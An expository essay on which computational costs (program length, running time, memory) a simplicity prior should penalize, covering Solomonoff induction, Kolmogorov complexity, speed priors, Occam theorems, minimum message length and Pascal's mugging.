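# Program length, running time and memory: which costs should make a hypothesis less probable

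## What does a simplicity prior measure, and which costs can it leave out?

A simplicity prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses, fixed before the evidence comes in, that gives simpler hypotheses more probability. It is a numerical version of Occam's razor, the medieval advice not to assume more entities than necessary. To measure simplicity, people usually write each hypothesis as a computer program that prints the observations. Programs differ in length, running time and memory use, and the program that does best on one measure often does very badly on another. Which hypotheses get more probability therefore depends on which of these measures the prior uses.

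A telescope records specks of light. They could be galaxies, each with billions of stars following the same few laws that hold in the laboratory, or they could be lights on a painted backdrop with nothing behind them. The laws fit into a short program, but running it for a whole universe takes an enormous amount of computation, and a backdrop would take far less. *Decoherence is Simple*, an essay in the online collection Read the Sequences, recalls that critics once raised Occam's razor against the suggestion that nebulae were distant galaxies. It treats this as a misuse of the razor, because a universe's size does not make it improbable. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) leans the other way. It argues that illusions should outnumber real things because they take less computation, much as most people have watched many nuclear explosions on a screen and none in person. This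 argument is about how many copies exist, so it is not quite about priors, but it depends on illusions being easier to compute. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that the standard prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. In *The New AI* he supposed that the history of our universe comes from a prior that gives less probability to histories that take longer to compute.

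### Hypotheses as programs

The probability of a hypothesis before the evidence is its prior, and its probability afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here $H$ is the hypothesis, $E$ is the observed evidence, and $P(E\mid H)$, the likelihood, is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. When we compare two hypotheses on the same evidence, $P(E)$ cancels, so the ratio of their posteriors is the ratio of their priors times the ratio of their likelihoods.

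A simplicity prior can be measured in bits, where each bit is a factor of two. *Pascal's Muggle*, an essay on hypotheses with very small priors, explains that a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts with a prior of about $2^{-20}$ and reaches roughly even odds once the evidence is 1,048,576 times likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Evidence can overcome such a low prior quickly. Suppose a coin seems to repeat the cycle heads, tails, tails, and the hypothesis that it is rigged takes 20 more bits to specify than the hypothesis that it is fair (an invented figure). Each flip that follows the cycle doubles the odds in favor of the rigged coin, so twenty such flips make the two hypotheses equally probable. After a hundred, the rigged coin is ahead by a factor of $2^{80}$.

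A simplicity prior measures the length of programs rather than sentences because English hides a lot of complexity inside single words. The Read the Sequences essay repeats the novelist Robert Heinlein's joke that the simplest explanation of anything is always that the woman down the street is a witch and she did it. In words, that explanation is shorter than nearly every physics paper. But in a program that predicts where a rock will be, second by second, as it rolls down a hill, a subroutine that simulates witches adds length without helping the prediction, whereas a subroutine that squares numbers may well be worth including.

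The programs need a computer to run on, usually a universal machine, which can run any program written for any other computer. (An ordinary laptop would qualify if it had unlimited memory.) A program may print the observations outright, or it may print a probability for each next observation. The first kind is easier to think about. Its likelihood is 1 when the output matches the observations and 0 when it does not, so Bayes' rule eliminates the programs that got something wrong and leaves the rest in their original proportions. Two programs that print exactly the same data keep the ratio of probabilities that the prior gave them, however much data there is. This is the situation with the galaxies and the backdrop, and it is why the choice of prior matters so much there.

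### Making the weights add up

The standard prior gives a program of $L$ bits the weight $2^{-L}$. Probabilities must total no more than 1, but these weights would have an infinite total if every string of bits were a program. The two strings of length 1 have a total weight of 1, the four strings of length 2 add another 1, and each greater length adds 1 more.

The solution is to use a prefix-free code, a set of programs in which no program is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The weights in a prefix-free code never total more than 1. If the universal machine reads flips of a fair coin, with heads for 1 and tails for 0, the chance that the flips begin with a particular program of $L$ bits is exactly $2^{-L}$, which is the program's weight. No run of flips can begin with two different programs, since the shorter would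 then be the beginning of the longer. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities total at most 1. The total can be less than 1 because some runs of flips never spell out a valid program.

Making programs prefix-free adds few bits. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang describes a scheme in which the machine first reads a row of 1s ending in a 0, which tells it how many digits the program's length has. It then reads the length, followed by the program itself. For a program of 1,000 bits, the length has ten binary digits, so the machine reads ten 1s, a 0, the ten digits and the program, for a total of 1,021 bits. The overhead grows roughly as twice the logarithm of the program's length.

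The coin-flip picture also gives a reason for the weights. Someone who assumed only that the world came from a program typed at random would arrive at $2^{-L}$ without having decided to favour short programs. Lang starts from this assumption and derives a form of Occam's razor, but regards the assumption as a useful model and doubts that it is literally true.

### Program length: K and the universal prior

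The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine $U$ print $x$ and halt:

$$K(x)=\min\{\,|p| : U(p)=x\,\}$$

The bars denote length in bits. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very small $K$, since a program that prints them needs only a few instructions and the number one million. The record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a $K$ of about a million. This is because there are $2^n$ strings of length $n$ but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. Most data do not compress, and data that compress a great deal need an explanation.

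There is no clock in this definition. As Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, note in their survey of how learning relates to compression, $K$ places no limit on how long the shortest program may take. It is also uncomputable. Someone who holds a 900-bit program for some data, and wonders whether 850 bits would be enough, may find a candidate still running after a trillion steps. It might print the data tomorrow, or never, and no general method can tell which. Any compressed version of the data gives an upper limit on $K$, but nobody can be sure in general that the limit is tight. A deadline removes the difficulty. Goldberg and colleagues also define $K^t(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps, and in principle one can find it by running every candidate for $t$ steps and looking. (Levin complexity sets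 no deadline and adds the logarithm of the running time to the length.)

The universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced in the early 1960s, gives every program its weight of $2^{-|p|}$ and ignores time and memory altogether. The prior probability of a string is then the total weight of the programs that print it:

$$P(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x}2^{-|p|}$$

Predicting from this prior and updating by Bayes' rule is called Solomonoff induction. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* notes that carrying it out would take infinite computing power, so it is only an ideal.

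The forum post *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* asks whether the sum favors a simple hypothesis twice, once because its program is short and again because that program has so many longer variants. A 1,000-bit program has an astronomical number of variants that print the same thing, since anyone can pad it with junk. These variants do add to the hypothesis's probability, but not by much. They have to share a total weight of 1 with every other program, and by the coding theorem $P(x)$ and $2^{-K(x)}$ differ by at most a constant factor. The shortest program for a string therefore accounts for at least a fixed fraction of the string's probability, no matter how many padded copies there are. This is why people can speak loosely of the universal prior as if it were $2^{-K(x)}$.

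### Changing the machine

All of this depends on the choice of $U$, and a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c$$

The constant $c$ depends on the two machines and not on $x$. Any program for $V$ can run on $U$ if we put an interpreter for $V$ in front of it, so $K_U(x)$ exceeds $K_V(x)$ by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with the machines swapped, and $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter.

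How reassuring this is depends on the question. An interpreter of a few thousand bits hardly matters when the data run to millions of incompressible bits, but it can reverse the order of two hypotheses whose lengths differ by a couple of hundred bits. With a 3000-bit interpreter, the constant factor in the prior can be as large as $2^{3000}$.

Some priors lack even this protection. Lang treats whole probabilistic laws as hypotheses and weights each by the chance that random bits will produce any of its descriptions. The resulting predictions of future data match those of Solomonoff's prior up to a constant factor, but the weight of a law can change by more than any constant when the machine changes. Two people with different machines could therefore expect much the same observations and still disagree greatly about what lies behind them. The dispute over galaxies is about what lies behind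 the lights, so good predictions alone will not settle which prior to use for it.

### Running time and memory

Running time is the number of steps the program takes to produce the observations. Memory is the working storage it uses while it runs, its scratch paper so to speak. The text of the program does not count towards memory, because the machine only reads it, and the output does not count because the machine only writes it. (If the text did count, no program could use less memory than its own length, and the two measures would be hard to tell apart.)

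Computer scientists call memory "space". Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, lists time, space and randomness among the resources that complexity theory studies. The word is ambiguous, because a long program also takes up space on a disk. In the comments under the Arbital article, one reader asks what evidence there is that "space complexity" is the right ultimate prior, evidently meaning Solomonoff's prior. Another replies that the prior depends on program length, which is the space needed to give the hypothesis to the machine, and not on the space the hypothesis needs to compute its answer. A short program can easily use far more memory than a long one. A one-line program can fill every hard disk on Earth with 1s, while a million-bit program can run with a few dozen bits of working memory.

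Time and memory constrain each other. Each step touches at most a fixed number of bits, so a program that runs for $t$ steps cannot use much more than $t$ bits of memory.

In the other direction, consider a program that uses $s$ bits of memory. Those bits can stand in $2^s$ different arrangements. If the program ever comes back to an arrangement it has been in before, at the same point in its instructions, it will do again exactly what it did the last time, and then again, forever. A program that halts therefore never repeats itself, and runs for at most about $2^s$ steps. (The "about" covers the point in the instructions, which multiplies the limit by something like the length of the program.)

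The second limit is very loose. A program with 400 bits of memory can run for around $2^{400}$ steps just by counting up from zero. So a long run implies hardly anything about memory, although a program that actually uses a huge amount of memory must run for a long time. A prior that penalizes running time can therefore disagree with one that penalizes memory, and both can disagree with the universal prior.

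### A sky survey with three explanations

Suppose a sky survey has produced one million bits of data, and three programs each print exactly those bits. The costs in this example are invented.

| Hypothesis | Program length (bits) | Running time (steps) | Memory (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1,000 | $2^{400}$ | $2^{300}$ |
| Backdrop | 1,200 | $2^{30}$ | $2^{20}$ |
| Recording | 1,000,000 | $2^{20}$ | $2^{5}$ |

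The law hypothesis is a 1,000-bit program that states the laws of physics and a starting condition, computes a universe with real galaxies in it, and prints what the telescope picked up. The backdrop hypothesis computes only the lights. Its program is 200 bits longer because it needs rules that make the lights look as if galaxies stood behind them, but it runs in about a billion steps, with enough memory to hold one copy of the picture. The recording hypothesis stores the survey verbatim in its program and copies it out at about one step per bit, using 32 bits of memory to keep its place.

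All three hypotheses print the survey perfectly, so the survey gives no reason to prefer one over another. The law hypothesis has the shortest program. The recording hypothesis uses the least time and memory but predicts nothing about the next night's sky, so a prior that penalized only time or only memory would reward rote memorization. The backdrop hypothesis isn't best on any single measure. It can win only under a prior that combines measures at a suitable exchange rate, meaning the number of bits of program length that a given amount of time or memory is worth.

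The figures for the law hypothesis are not entirely arbitrary. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), estimated how much computing the universe can have done since it began. Quantum mechanics sets a ceiling on the number of elementary operations a system can perform per second, in proportion to its energy. Lloyd took the energy of the matter inside the cosmic horizon, multiplied it by the age of the universe and divided by the reduced Planck constant:

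$$\text{operations}\approx\frac{\rho c^5t^4}{\hbar}$$

This comes to roughly $10^{120}$ operations for a density $\rho$ of about $10^{-27}$ kilograms per cubic metre and an age $t$ of about $10^{10}$ years. Entropy also limits the number of bits that matter and energy can hold, which Lloyd put at about $10^{90}$. These two limits are close to $2^{400}$ and $2^{300}$. If gravity can store information too, the second rises to about $10^{120}$, though he warned that a firm figure would need a full quantum theory of gravity.

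Lloyd also read his figures as the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the whole universe accurately. $K$ is normally defined using a non-quantum machine, which, as far as anyone knows, needs exponentially more steps to simulate quantum physics in general. So $2^{400}$ steps is probably a large underestimate of the running time under the law hypothesis.

The example also makes an assumption in favour of the backdrop hypothesis, and arguably a more generous one. It assumes that a shortcut which adds 200 bits to the program can produce the galaxy positions recorded in the survey. In a universe that runs on laws, those positions result from billions of years of history, so a program that skips the history needs another way to produce them. If it stores them, its length grows towards that of the recording. Otherwise it needs a shortcut that yields the same positions with a tiny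 fraction of the computation, and nobody has shown that one exists for the real sky.

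## Why do the standard theories count only program length?

Under the universal prior, the law hypothesis is $2^{200}$ times as probable as the backdrop hypothesis because its program is 200 bits shorter. The $2^{400}$ steps and $2^{300}$ bits of memory that this program needs make no difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this in his 2008 essay *Decoherence is Simple*, arguing that the bits of a program select between mutually exclusive possibilities, while the time and memory it uses do not.

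### Bits, steps and shares of probability

Programs that begin with the same sixteen bits fall into two separate groups, depending on whether the seventeenth bit is 0 or 1, and the two groups must share the probability of the sixteen bits. If each bit splits the probability equally, a program of $L$ bits gets $2^{-L}$, the same weight that random coin flips gave it. Steps of computation don't split the probability further, because the program's text already determines each step, so there are no alternative steps to divide it among.

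Yudkowsky illustrates this with a lottery that sells a million tickets. "Someone will win" is far more probable than "my friend will win", even though it involves a million people instead of one, because it is true whichever ticket comes up. On this view, a theory is less probable the more it has to specify. The law hypothesis computes billions of stars without specifying them one by one, so it would be a mistake to lower its probability a little for each star, as if each were a further claim that might be false.

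But a penalty for time need not rest on that mistake. Consider again the code whose only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Suppose the first program is slow, and we cut its weight to a quarter of what it was. The weights are now 1/8, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which total 5/8, and dividing by the total gives 1/5, 2/5, 1/5 and 1/5. This is a perfectly good probability distribution. The same goes for any factor $d(p)$ that is at most 1, stays above 0 and shrinks as the program $p$ gets slower:

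$$P_d(p)=\frac{2^{-|p|}\,d(p)}{\sum_q 2^{-|q|}\,d(q)}$$

Mutual exclusivity also doesn't explain why the two groups should get equal shares. That comes from the story about a fair coin, and a slightly different story charges for time as well. Suppose the machine has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking down at each step. Now every step does involve two mutually exclusive possibilities, breaking down and carrying on. The backdrop program, with its $2^{30}$ steps, would finish about a third of the time, and the law program essentially never would. (Nobody has to believe this story, but it is no less coherent than the one about the coin.)

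Yudkowsky's argument removes one bad reason for penalizing large computations, but leaves open whether there are better ones. He also argues from history that a razor that penalized large universes would have done badly, because astronomers kept discovering that the universe was larger than they had thought.

### Dominance and the bound on prediction error

Another defence of the universal prior is that it predicts well. Let each hypothesis $\mu$ give a probability to every string of data, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes those probabilities. Give each hypothesis the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and predict with the weighted sum, $\xi$. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every hypothesis $\mu$ and every string $x$,

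$$\xi(x)=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)\;\ge\;2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

This property is called dominance. The universal prior has it too, up to a constant factor. A computable prior can never give a string more than a fixed multiple of the probability that the universal prior gives it.

Dominance limits the total error. Suppose we score a predictor by minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that it gave to what actually happened. It loses nothing if it was certain and right, one bit if it gave the outcome a probability of 1/2, and two bits for 1/4. These losses add up, over a whole sequence, to minus the logarithm of the probability of the sequence. Taking logarithms of the inequality above therefore gives

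$$-\log_2\xi(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\mu(x)+K(\mu)$$

On any data, however long, $\xi$ loses at most $K(\mu)$ bits more than $\mu$ does. If the data come from $\mu$, the expected excess is also at most $K(\mu)$ bits. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, credits the corresponding bound for the universal prior to a proof that Solomonoff published in 1978.

Suppose the true law takes 1,000 bits to write as a program. Someone who predicts with $\xi$ will lose at most 1,000 bits more in total than someone who knew the law from the start. Over a million observations, that averages at most a thousandth of a bit per observation. If the law is deterministic, the person who knows it loses nothing, so the total loss of $\xi$ is at most 1,000 bits. Each time $\xi$ gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, it adds at least one bit to that loss, so this can happen at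 most 1,000 times. By the same reasoning, $\xi$ can give the actual next bit a probability below 90% at most 6,578 times.

The proof of this guarantee hardly uses program length. If we replace $2^{-K(\mu)}$ with any positive weight $w(\mu)$, the same steps give a bound of $-\log_2 w(\mu)$, and Sterkenburg points out that every Bayesian predictor has this guarantee for the hypotheses in its own prior. If we cut the law's weight by a factor of $2^{50}$ because it is slow, the bound rises from 1,000 bits to at most 1,050. If we give some million-bit program a weight of 1/1,024, its bound is ten bits. Dominance is therefore a weak argument against a fixed penalty. It is a stronger argument against a penalty that keeps growing as a program computes more observations, because the excess loss can then grow without limit, and speed priors give up some accuracy for this reason.

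### Choosing a machine is choosing the weights

Sterkenburg rejects an argument that he finds in many writings on the subject. The argument is that the universal prior prefers data that compress well, and mathematicians have proved that it predicts well, so a preference for simplicity must lead to the truth. His objection uses a theorem that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. It concerns two ways to construct a prior. One is to feed random bits to any universal machine, and the other is to average over every effective hypothesis, with any effective choice of positive weights. (A hypothesis is effective if a program can approximate its probabilities ever more closely from below, though perhaps without revealing how close it has come.) According to the theorem, both methods produce exactly the same set of priors.

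Choosing a universal machine therefore amounts to choosing prior weights for the hypotheses. The resulting priors predict well because they include every effective hypothesis, and the proof that they predict well assumes that the data come from an effective source. In Sterkenburg's view, that assumption explains the predictive success that people credit to simplicity.

The coin does not have to be fair. If it comes up 1 nine times in ten, a program of ten 1s has a weight of about 0.35, and an equally long program of ten 0s has a weight of one in ten billion. But Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that this biased coin gives the same collection of priors as a fair one, once we consider all the universal machines compatible with the biased coin. He concludes that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds to dominance as an explanation of good prediction.

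In the sky survey, then, counting only program length does little by itself to determine which hypothesis is more probable. Someone who wants the galaxies to be less probable than the backdrop could choose a machine on which the backdrop's rules are a single built-in instruction. The backdrop would then have the shorter program and be more probable, even with no penalty for running time.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives a simpler case, a sequence that begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones takes several more, so another zero seems the better bet. On another universal machine, "ten zeros, then ones" might be a basic instruction, and the switch would be the simpler hypothesis. Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented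 colour grue, which describes emeralds that are either green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. People using different machines could see the same ten zeros and bet on opposite outcomes.

The usual reply is that predictions from different universal priors will come to agree. Any two universal priors dominate each other, so by a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, each gives probability 1 to their predictions converging as data accumulate. The theorem does not show how long this will take, and agreement about the lights would still not settle whether there are galaxies behind them. Sterkenburg observes that there is no principled way to single out one machine as the natural one. Solomonoff wrote in 2009 that he had long considered the dependence on a machine a serious flaw and had looked for an objective choice. He eventually accepted that the choice is subjective and lets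 people put in what they already know.

### Neth's dilemma

The universal prior is uncomputable, so nobody can use it. Its defenders reply that people can approximate it, for instance by searching for a fixed time for programs that print the data and using the shortest one found. Neth argues that this reply is in tension with the reply about convergence.

His argument relies on a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable prior, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit that the prior gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the prior is. But the prior never predicts its bits better than guessing would, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

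Laplace's rule of succession is an easy example. After $k$ ones in $n$ bits, it gives a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ that the next bit is a one. Suppose we build a sequence by always choosing the bit to which the rule gives the lower probability, and choosing 0 when the two are equally probable. The first bit is then 0. The rule now gives a one a probability of 1/3, so the second bit is 1. The two outcomes are then equally probable, so the third bit is 0. The probability of a one is now 2/5, so the fourth bit is 1. Continuing this way produces the sequence 01010101... A better predictor would detect this simple pattern, but if it is computable, it fails in the same way on some other sequence.

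Every computable approximation to the universal prior therefore rules out some computable sequence, and two approximations can rule out different ones. Neither then has to dominate the other, so the convergence theorem may no longer apply. Neth cites a result by Nielsen and Stewart (2018) that makes the problem worse. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two priors moving towards the greatest possible disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence. The defender can keep the guarantee of convergence and accept an unusable prior, or use an approximation and lose the guarantee. Requiring all approximations to rule out the same sequences would restore convergence, but this would require an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability.

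Neth considers the reply that the universal prior might be my real prior, and the approximations only tools for working out what it implies. He doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, though he admits that this depends on what it takes to have a prior, which he leaves open. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg describes a further problem. A program can approximate the universal prior's predictions in the limit, but nobody can be sure that each new estimate is better than the last. At some point we have to stop and make a prediction. If a computable procedure decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction works against it.

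An approximation with a deadline also makes running time matter. If the search gives each program $2^{100}$ steps, the law program will not finish printing the survey and will get no weight, so the search will favor the backdrop program. Any search of this kind would do the same with any deadline that people could meet, though a defender of the universal prior could call this an error of the approximation.

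### The tail argument

Another argument for Occam's razor needs no machine and no coin. Huemer (2009) calls it the boundary asymmetry account in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?* and traces it to the statistician Harold Jeffreys. There is a simplest theory (or several tied for simplest) but no most complex one, since we can always add something. If infinitely many theories share a total probability of 1, their probabilities must shrink towards zero. For example, at most a thousand hypotheses can have a probability of one in a thousand or more. Since there are only finitely many programs of each length, all sufficiently long programs must fall below any probability threshold we choose.

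The forum post *Blunt Razor* states that, for any hypothesis, only finitely many others are either more complex and more probable, or less complex and less probable.

Because "finitely many" can be a very large number, a prior could give almost all its probability to programs of exactly a trillion bits and still satisfy this condition. Huemer acknowledges that probability may rise and fall before it finally declines toward zero, although he thinks a peak at some particular level of complexity would look arbitrary. In the comments on *Against Occam's Razor*, one reader sets out the tail argument and another replies that it is a bit of a technicality. People could write down only a finite number of hypotheses in the lifetime of the universe, and a prior can rank those in any order.

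The argument also leaves complexity undefined. *A Proof of Occam's Razor*, a 2010 forum post, gave a version of the argument. A critic replaced "complexity" with "flubbity" and observed that the proof still worked, as long as only finitely many hypotheses had any given level of flubbity. The post itself lists that condition and says any reasonable measure of simplicity would meet it.

Running time meets this condition. If a machine reads at most one bit of its program per step, it can read at most $t$ bits in $t$ steps, so only finitely many programs finish within $t$ steps. The tail argument therefore supports a weak preference for fast programs just as well as it supports one for short programs. Memory alone does not meet the condition. Suppose a program stores data verbatim, with a marker before each bit to show that another bit follows. The machine can copy out the data as it reads, without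 keeping count, so programs of this kind can run in the same few bits of memory however long they are. There are infinitely many of them, and the tail argument doesn't determine whether they should be more probable than programs that need slightly more memory.

Huemer discusses another account, based on the number of complex theories, that gets closer to the universal prior. Suppose each length $L$ gets a share of the probability, divided equally among the $2^L$ strings of that length. If the share is $1/(L(L+1))$, the shares total 1, and each string of 1,000 bits gets about $2^{-1020}$. That is close to $2^{-L}$, and it does not assume that the world is probably simple. Huemer notes that even if we thought the world was more likely to be complex than simple, we could still give each complex theory less probability than each simple one, because there are so many more complex theories.

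But this depends on how we sort the hypotheses before we divide the probability among them. If we sorted them by length plus the logarithm of running time, and divided the probability in the same way, slow programs would get less of it than fast programs of the same length.

### Occam theorems in learning theory

Computer scientists have proved theorems that seem to connect short hypotheses with true ones more directly. The theorems belong to probably approximately correct learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner sees $m$ examples, drawn independently and labelled by an unknown rule, and looks for a rule that fits all of them. A rule that is wrong in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases has a chance of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ of fitting every example. If the learner considers $C$ rules, then

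$$P(\text{some bad rule fits})\;\le\;C(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Fewer than $2^{100}$ rules are shorter than 100 bits. With $C=2^{100}$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, about 8,300 examples bring this chance below one in a million. So a learner who finds a rule shorter than 100 bits that fits 8,300 examples has good reason to expect it to be at least 99% accurate on new examples from the same source.

In 1987 Blumer and colleagues gave the name "Occam algorithms" to learning procedures that efficiently find short rules that fit a set of examples. The rule's length must grow more slowly than the number of examples, but the rule need not be the shortest, because finding the shortest is computationally intractable for some kinds of rule. The algorithm must also run in time polynomial in the size of the sample. This requirement limits how long the learner may search, but it does not count a hypothesis's running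 time as evidence against it.

Daniel Herrmann argued in 2020 that these theorems do not justify Occam's razor. The proof uses the number of rules the learner considers, but not their length. By Herrmann's reasoning, a learner who considered only the $2^{100}$ most complex rules would do equally well. Shalizi (2010), in *“Occam”-style Bounds for Long Programs*, had already denied that such results prove the razor.

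Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, think Herrmann's "anti-Occam" algorithm doesn't work as he describes it, because if descriptions can be arbitrarily long, there are no most complex ones to choose. A more serious problem is that the learner's list has to include the true rule, or one close enough to it, and a list of long rules will usually leave it out. A learner who starts with short rules and keeps raising the length limit will eventually reach the true rule, but one who starts elsewhere needs to know something about it in advance. Keinath-Esmail and Louis imagine an algorithm that considers only rules whose code numbers come from a formula involving Ramanujan primes and the Riemann zeta function. It would learn very efficiently if the true rule had such a code number, but nobody would have any reason to try it without already knowing this.

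Herrmann could reply that starting with short rules is then just a convenient order in which to search. Keinath-Esmail and Louis more or less agree, accepting that the theorems do not show short rules to be more credible. Other measures with a lowest value could in principle organize the search, though length does so efficiently because there are few short rules and many long ones. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which a preference for simple rules does no better on average than random guessing if we count every possible true rule equally. The preference's success therefore depends on which rules the world actually contains. We can't learn that from the Occam theorems, and they give no reason to leave out a hypothesis's running time.

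### Minimum message length

Minimum message length, which the statistician Chris Wallace and his colleagues developed, is a method of inference that treats a hypothesis as part of a message. The sender first states a hypothesis and then describes the data with a code that would be efficient if the hypothesis were true. The best hypothesis is the one that makes the whole message shortest. With ideal codes, the total length is

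$$-\log_2 P(H)-\log_2 P(E\mid H)$$

so for a given list of hypotheses, the shortest message corresponds to the highest posterior probability. To use an example of Yudkowsky's, a sender with thousands of measurements of rocks rolling down hills can save a lot of space by stating Galileo's law first. The receiver may need to do a great deal of work to reconstruct the data, but the method does not count that work.

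Yudkowsky wrote that the most developed forms of minimum message length and Solomonoff induction "were proven equivalent". The developers of minimum message length were more cautious. Wallace and Dowe (1999) set out to connect the two approaches in *Minimum Message Length and Kolmogorov Complexity*, but in their *Rejoinder* to comments on the paper, they called it "only a first step towards a satisfactory linkage" between complexity theory and inference based on codes. Earlier, in *False Oracles and SMML Estimators*, Wallace (1996) described minimum message length as an application of Solomonoff's general approach that was "closely related" to Kolmogorov's idea of complexity.

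The two methods can also make different predictions, because minimum message length chooses one hypothesis while Solomonoff induction averages over all of them. Suppose one hypothesis gives a message of 100 bits and predicts that the next observation will be a 1, and three others give messages of 101 bits each and predict a 0. Minimum message length chooses the 100-bit hypothesis and predicts a 1. If we average over the four, the three longer ones together have one and a half times the weight of the shortest, so a 0 has a probability of 60%. The two methods are therefore not equivalent, although both count the length of the description and ignore the computation.

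In the case of messages, that choice is to count the bits the sender transmits and ignore the time the receiver spends decoding them. If decoding time were added to the length, a longer message that was quicker to decode might have a lower total. In the sky survey, the law's message is 200 bits shorter than the backdrop's but takes $2^{370}$ times as many steps to decode, so the backdrop would have the lower total if the extra steps counted as more than 200 bits.

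## Which absurd hypotheses does program length alone let in?

Under the universal prior, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, but a few extra bits can multiply its computation by a factor too large to write down. The prior doesn't penalize this extra computation. It therefore gives some probability to worlds in which a stranger on the street can kill more people than there are atoms in the visible universe, and this probability hardly falls as the number of people grows.

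### Short programs for enormous numbers

The computer scientist Donald Knuth invented a notation for such numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so $3\uparrow3$ is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so $3\uparrow\uparrow3$ is $3^{3^3}$, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, which makes $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$ a tower of 3s with 7,625,597,484,987 levels. In general, with $\uparrow^n$ for a row of $n$ arrows and $n$ greater than 1,

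$$a\uparrow^{n}1=a,\qquad a\uparrow^{n}b=a\uparrow^{n-1}\bigl(a\uparrow^{n}(b-1)\bigr)$$

A program for this rule takes a few lines, and its only inputs are the two numbers and the number of arrows. Going from four arrows to a thousand adds about twenty bits. Most numbers of this size have no short program, for the same reason that most data do not compress, but someone making a huge threat can pick one of the exceptions.

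### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill $N = 3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$ people.

The threat is harder to write as a program than to say in English. Our world would have to be a simulation inside a larger world with practically unlimited computing power, and the stranger would need a way to contact whoever runs it. Suppose this takes 10,000 bits (an invented figure) more than the ordinary explanation that the stranger is lying. The threat then has a probability of about $2^{-10{,}000}$, and the expected number of deaths is $N/2^{10{,}000}$. Dividing removes about 3,010 digits from $N$, but $N$ has far more digits than the visible universe has atoms, so the result is still enormous. Expected utility is the value of each possible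 outcome times its probability, added up over all outcomes. Someone who always maximizes it and counts every death equally should hand over the five dollars.

In his original wager, Pascal argued that a chance of infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. A familiar reply is that for every god who rewards believers there might be another who rewards only atheists, so the infinite rewards cancel. Yudkowsky doubted that finite numbers would cancel so exactly. The stranger might kill the people only if we do pay, but if refusing is more likely to cause the deaths than paying is, even by a margin of $2^{-20{,}000}$, then refusing still causes $N/2^{20{,}000}$ more expected deaths. One reader of the essay pointed out that people keep their word more often than chance, which is enough to create a margin.

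The number has to be very large for this to work. A googol is $10^{100}$, or about $2^{332}$, so a program more than 332 bits longer than its rival is improbable enough to outweigh a threat to a googol people. For a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol, the program would have to be more than three googol bits longer. In *Pascal’s Muggle*, Yudkowsky complained that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the story used only a quintillion ($10^{18}$) days of happiness. The probability that a stranger really has the powers he claims is easily less than one in $10^{18}$.

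The problem also arises without a mugger, as de Blanc (2007) showed in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. He considered an agent that has tried some inputs to an unknown environment and is deciding whether to try a new one. The agent gives positive probability to every computable environment that fits the tests so far. Let $B(n)$ be the largest output that any of the first $n$ programs gives for the new input. $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each of these record outputs, de Blanc constructed an environment that fits the tests and has an outcome whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the record. The utilities therefore grow as fast as $B$, while the probabilities shrink no faster than some computable function. Infinitely many terms in the expected utility sum are then at least 1 in absolute value, so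 the sum does not converge.

De Blanc's theorem applies to any prior that stays above some positive computable function of the program's number. It would still apply with a steeper penalty for length, because even $2^{-2^{L}}$ is positive and computable. A penalty for running time can avoid the theorem, because running times outgrow every computable function.

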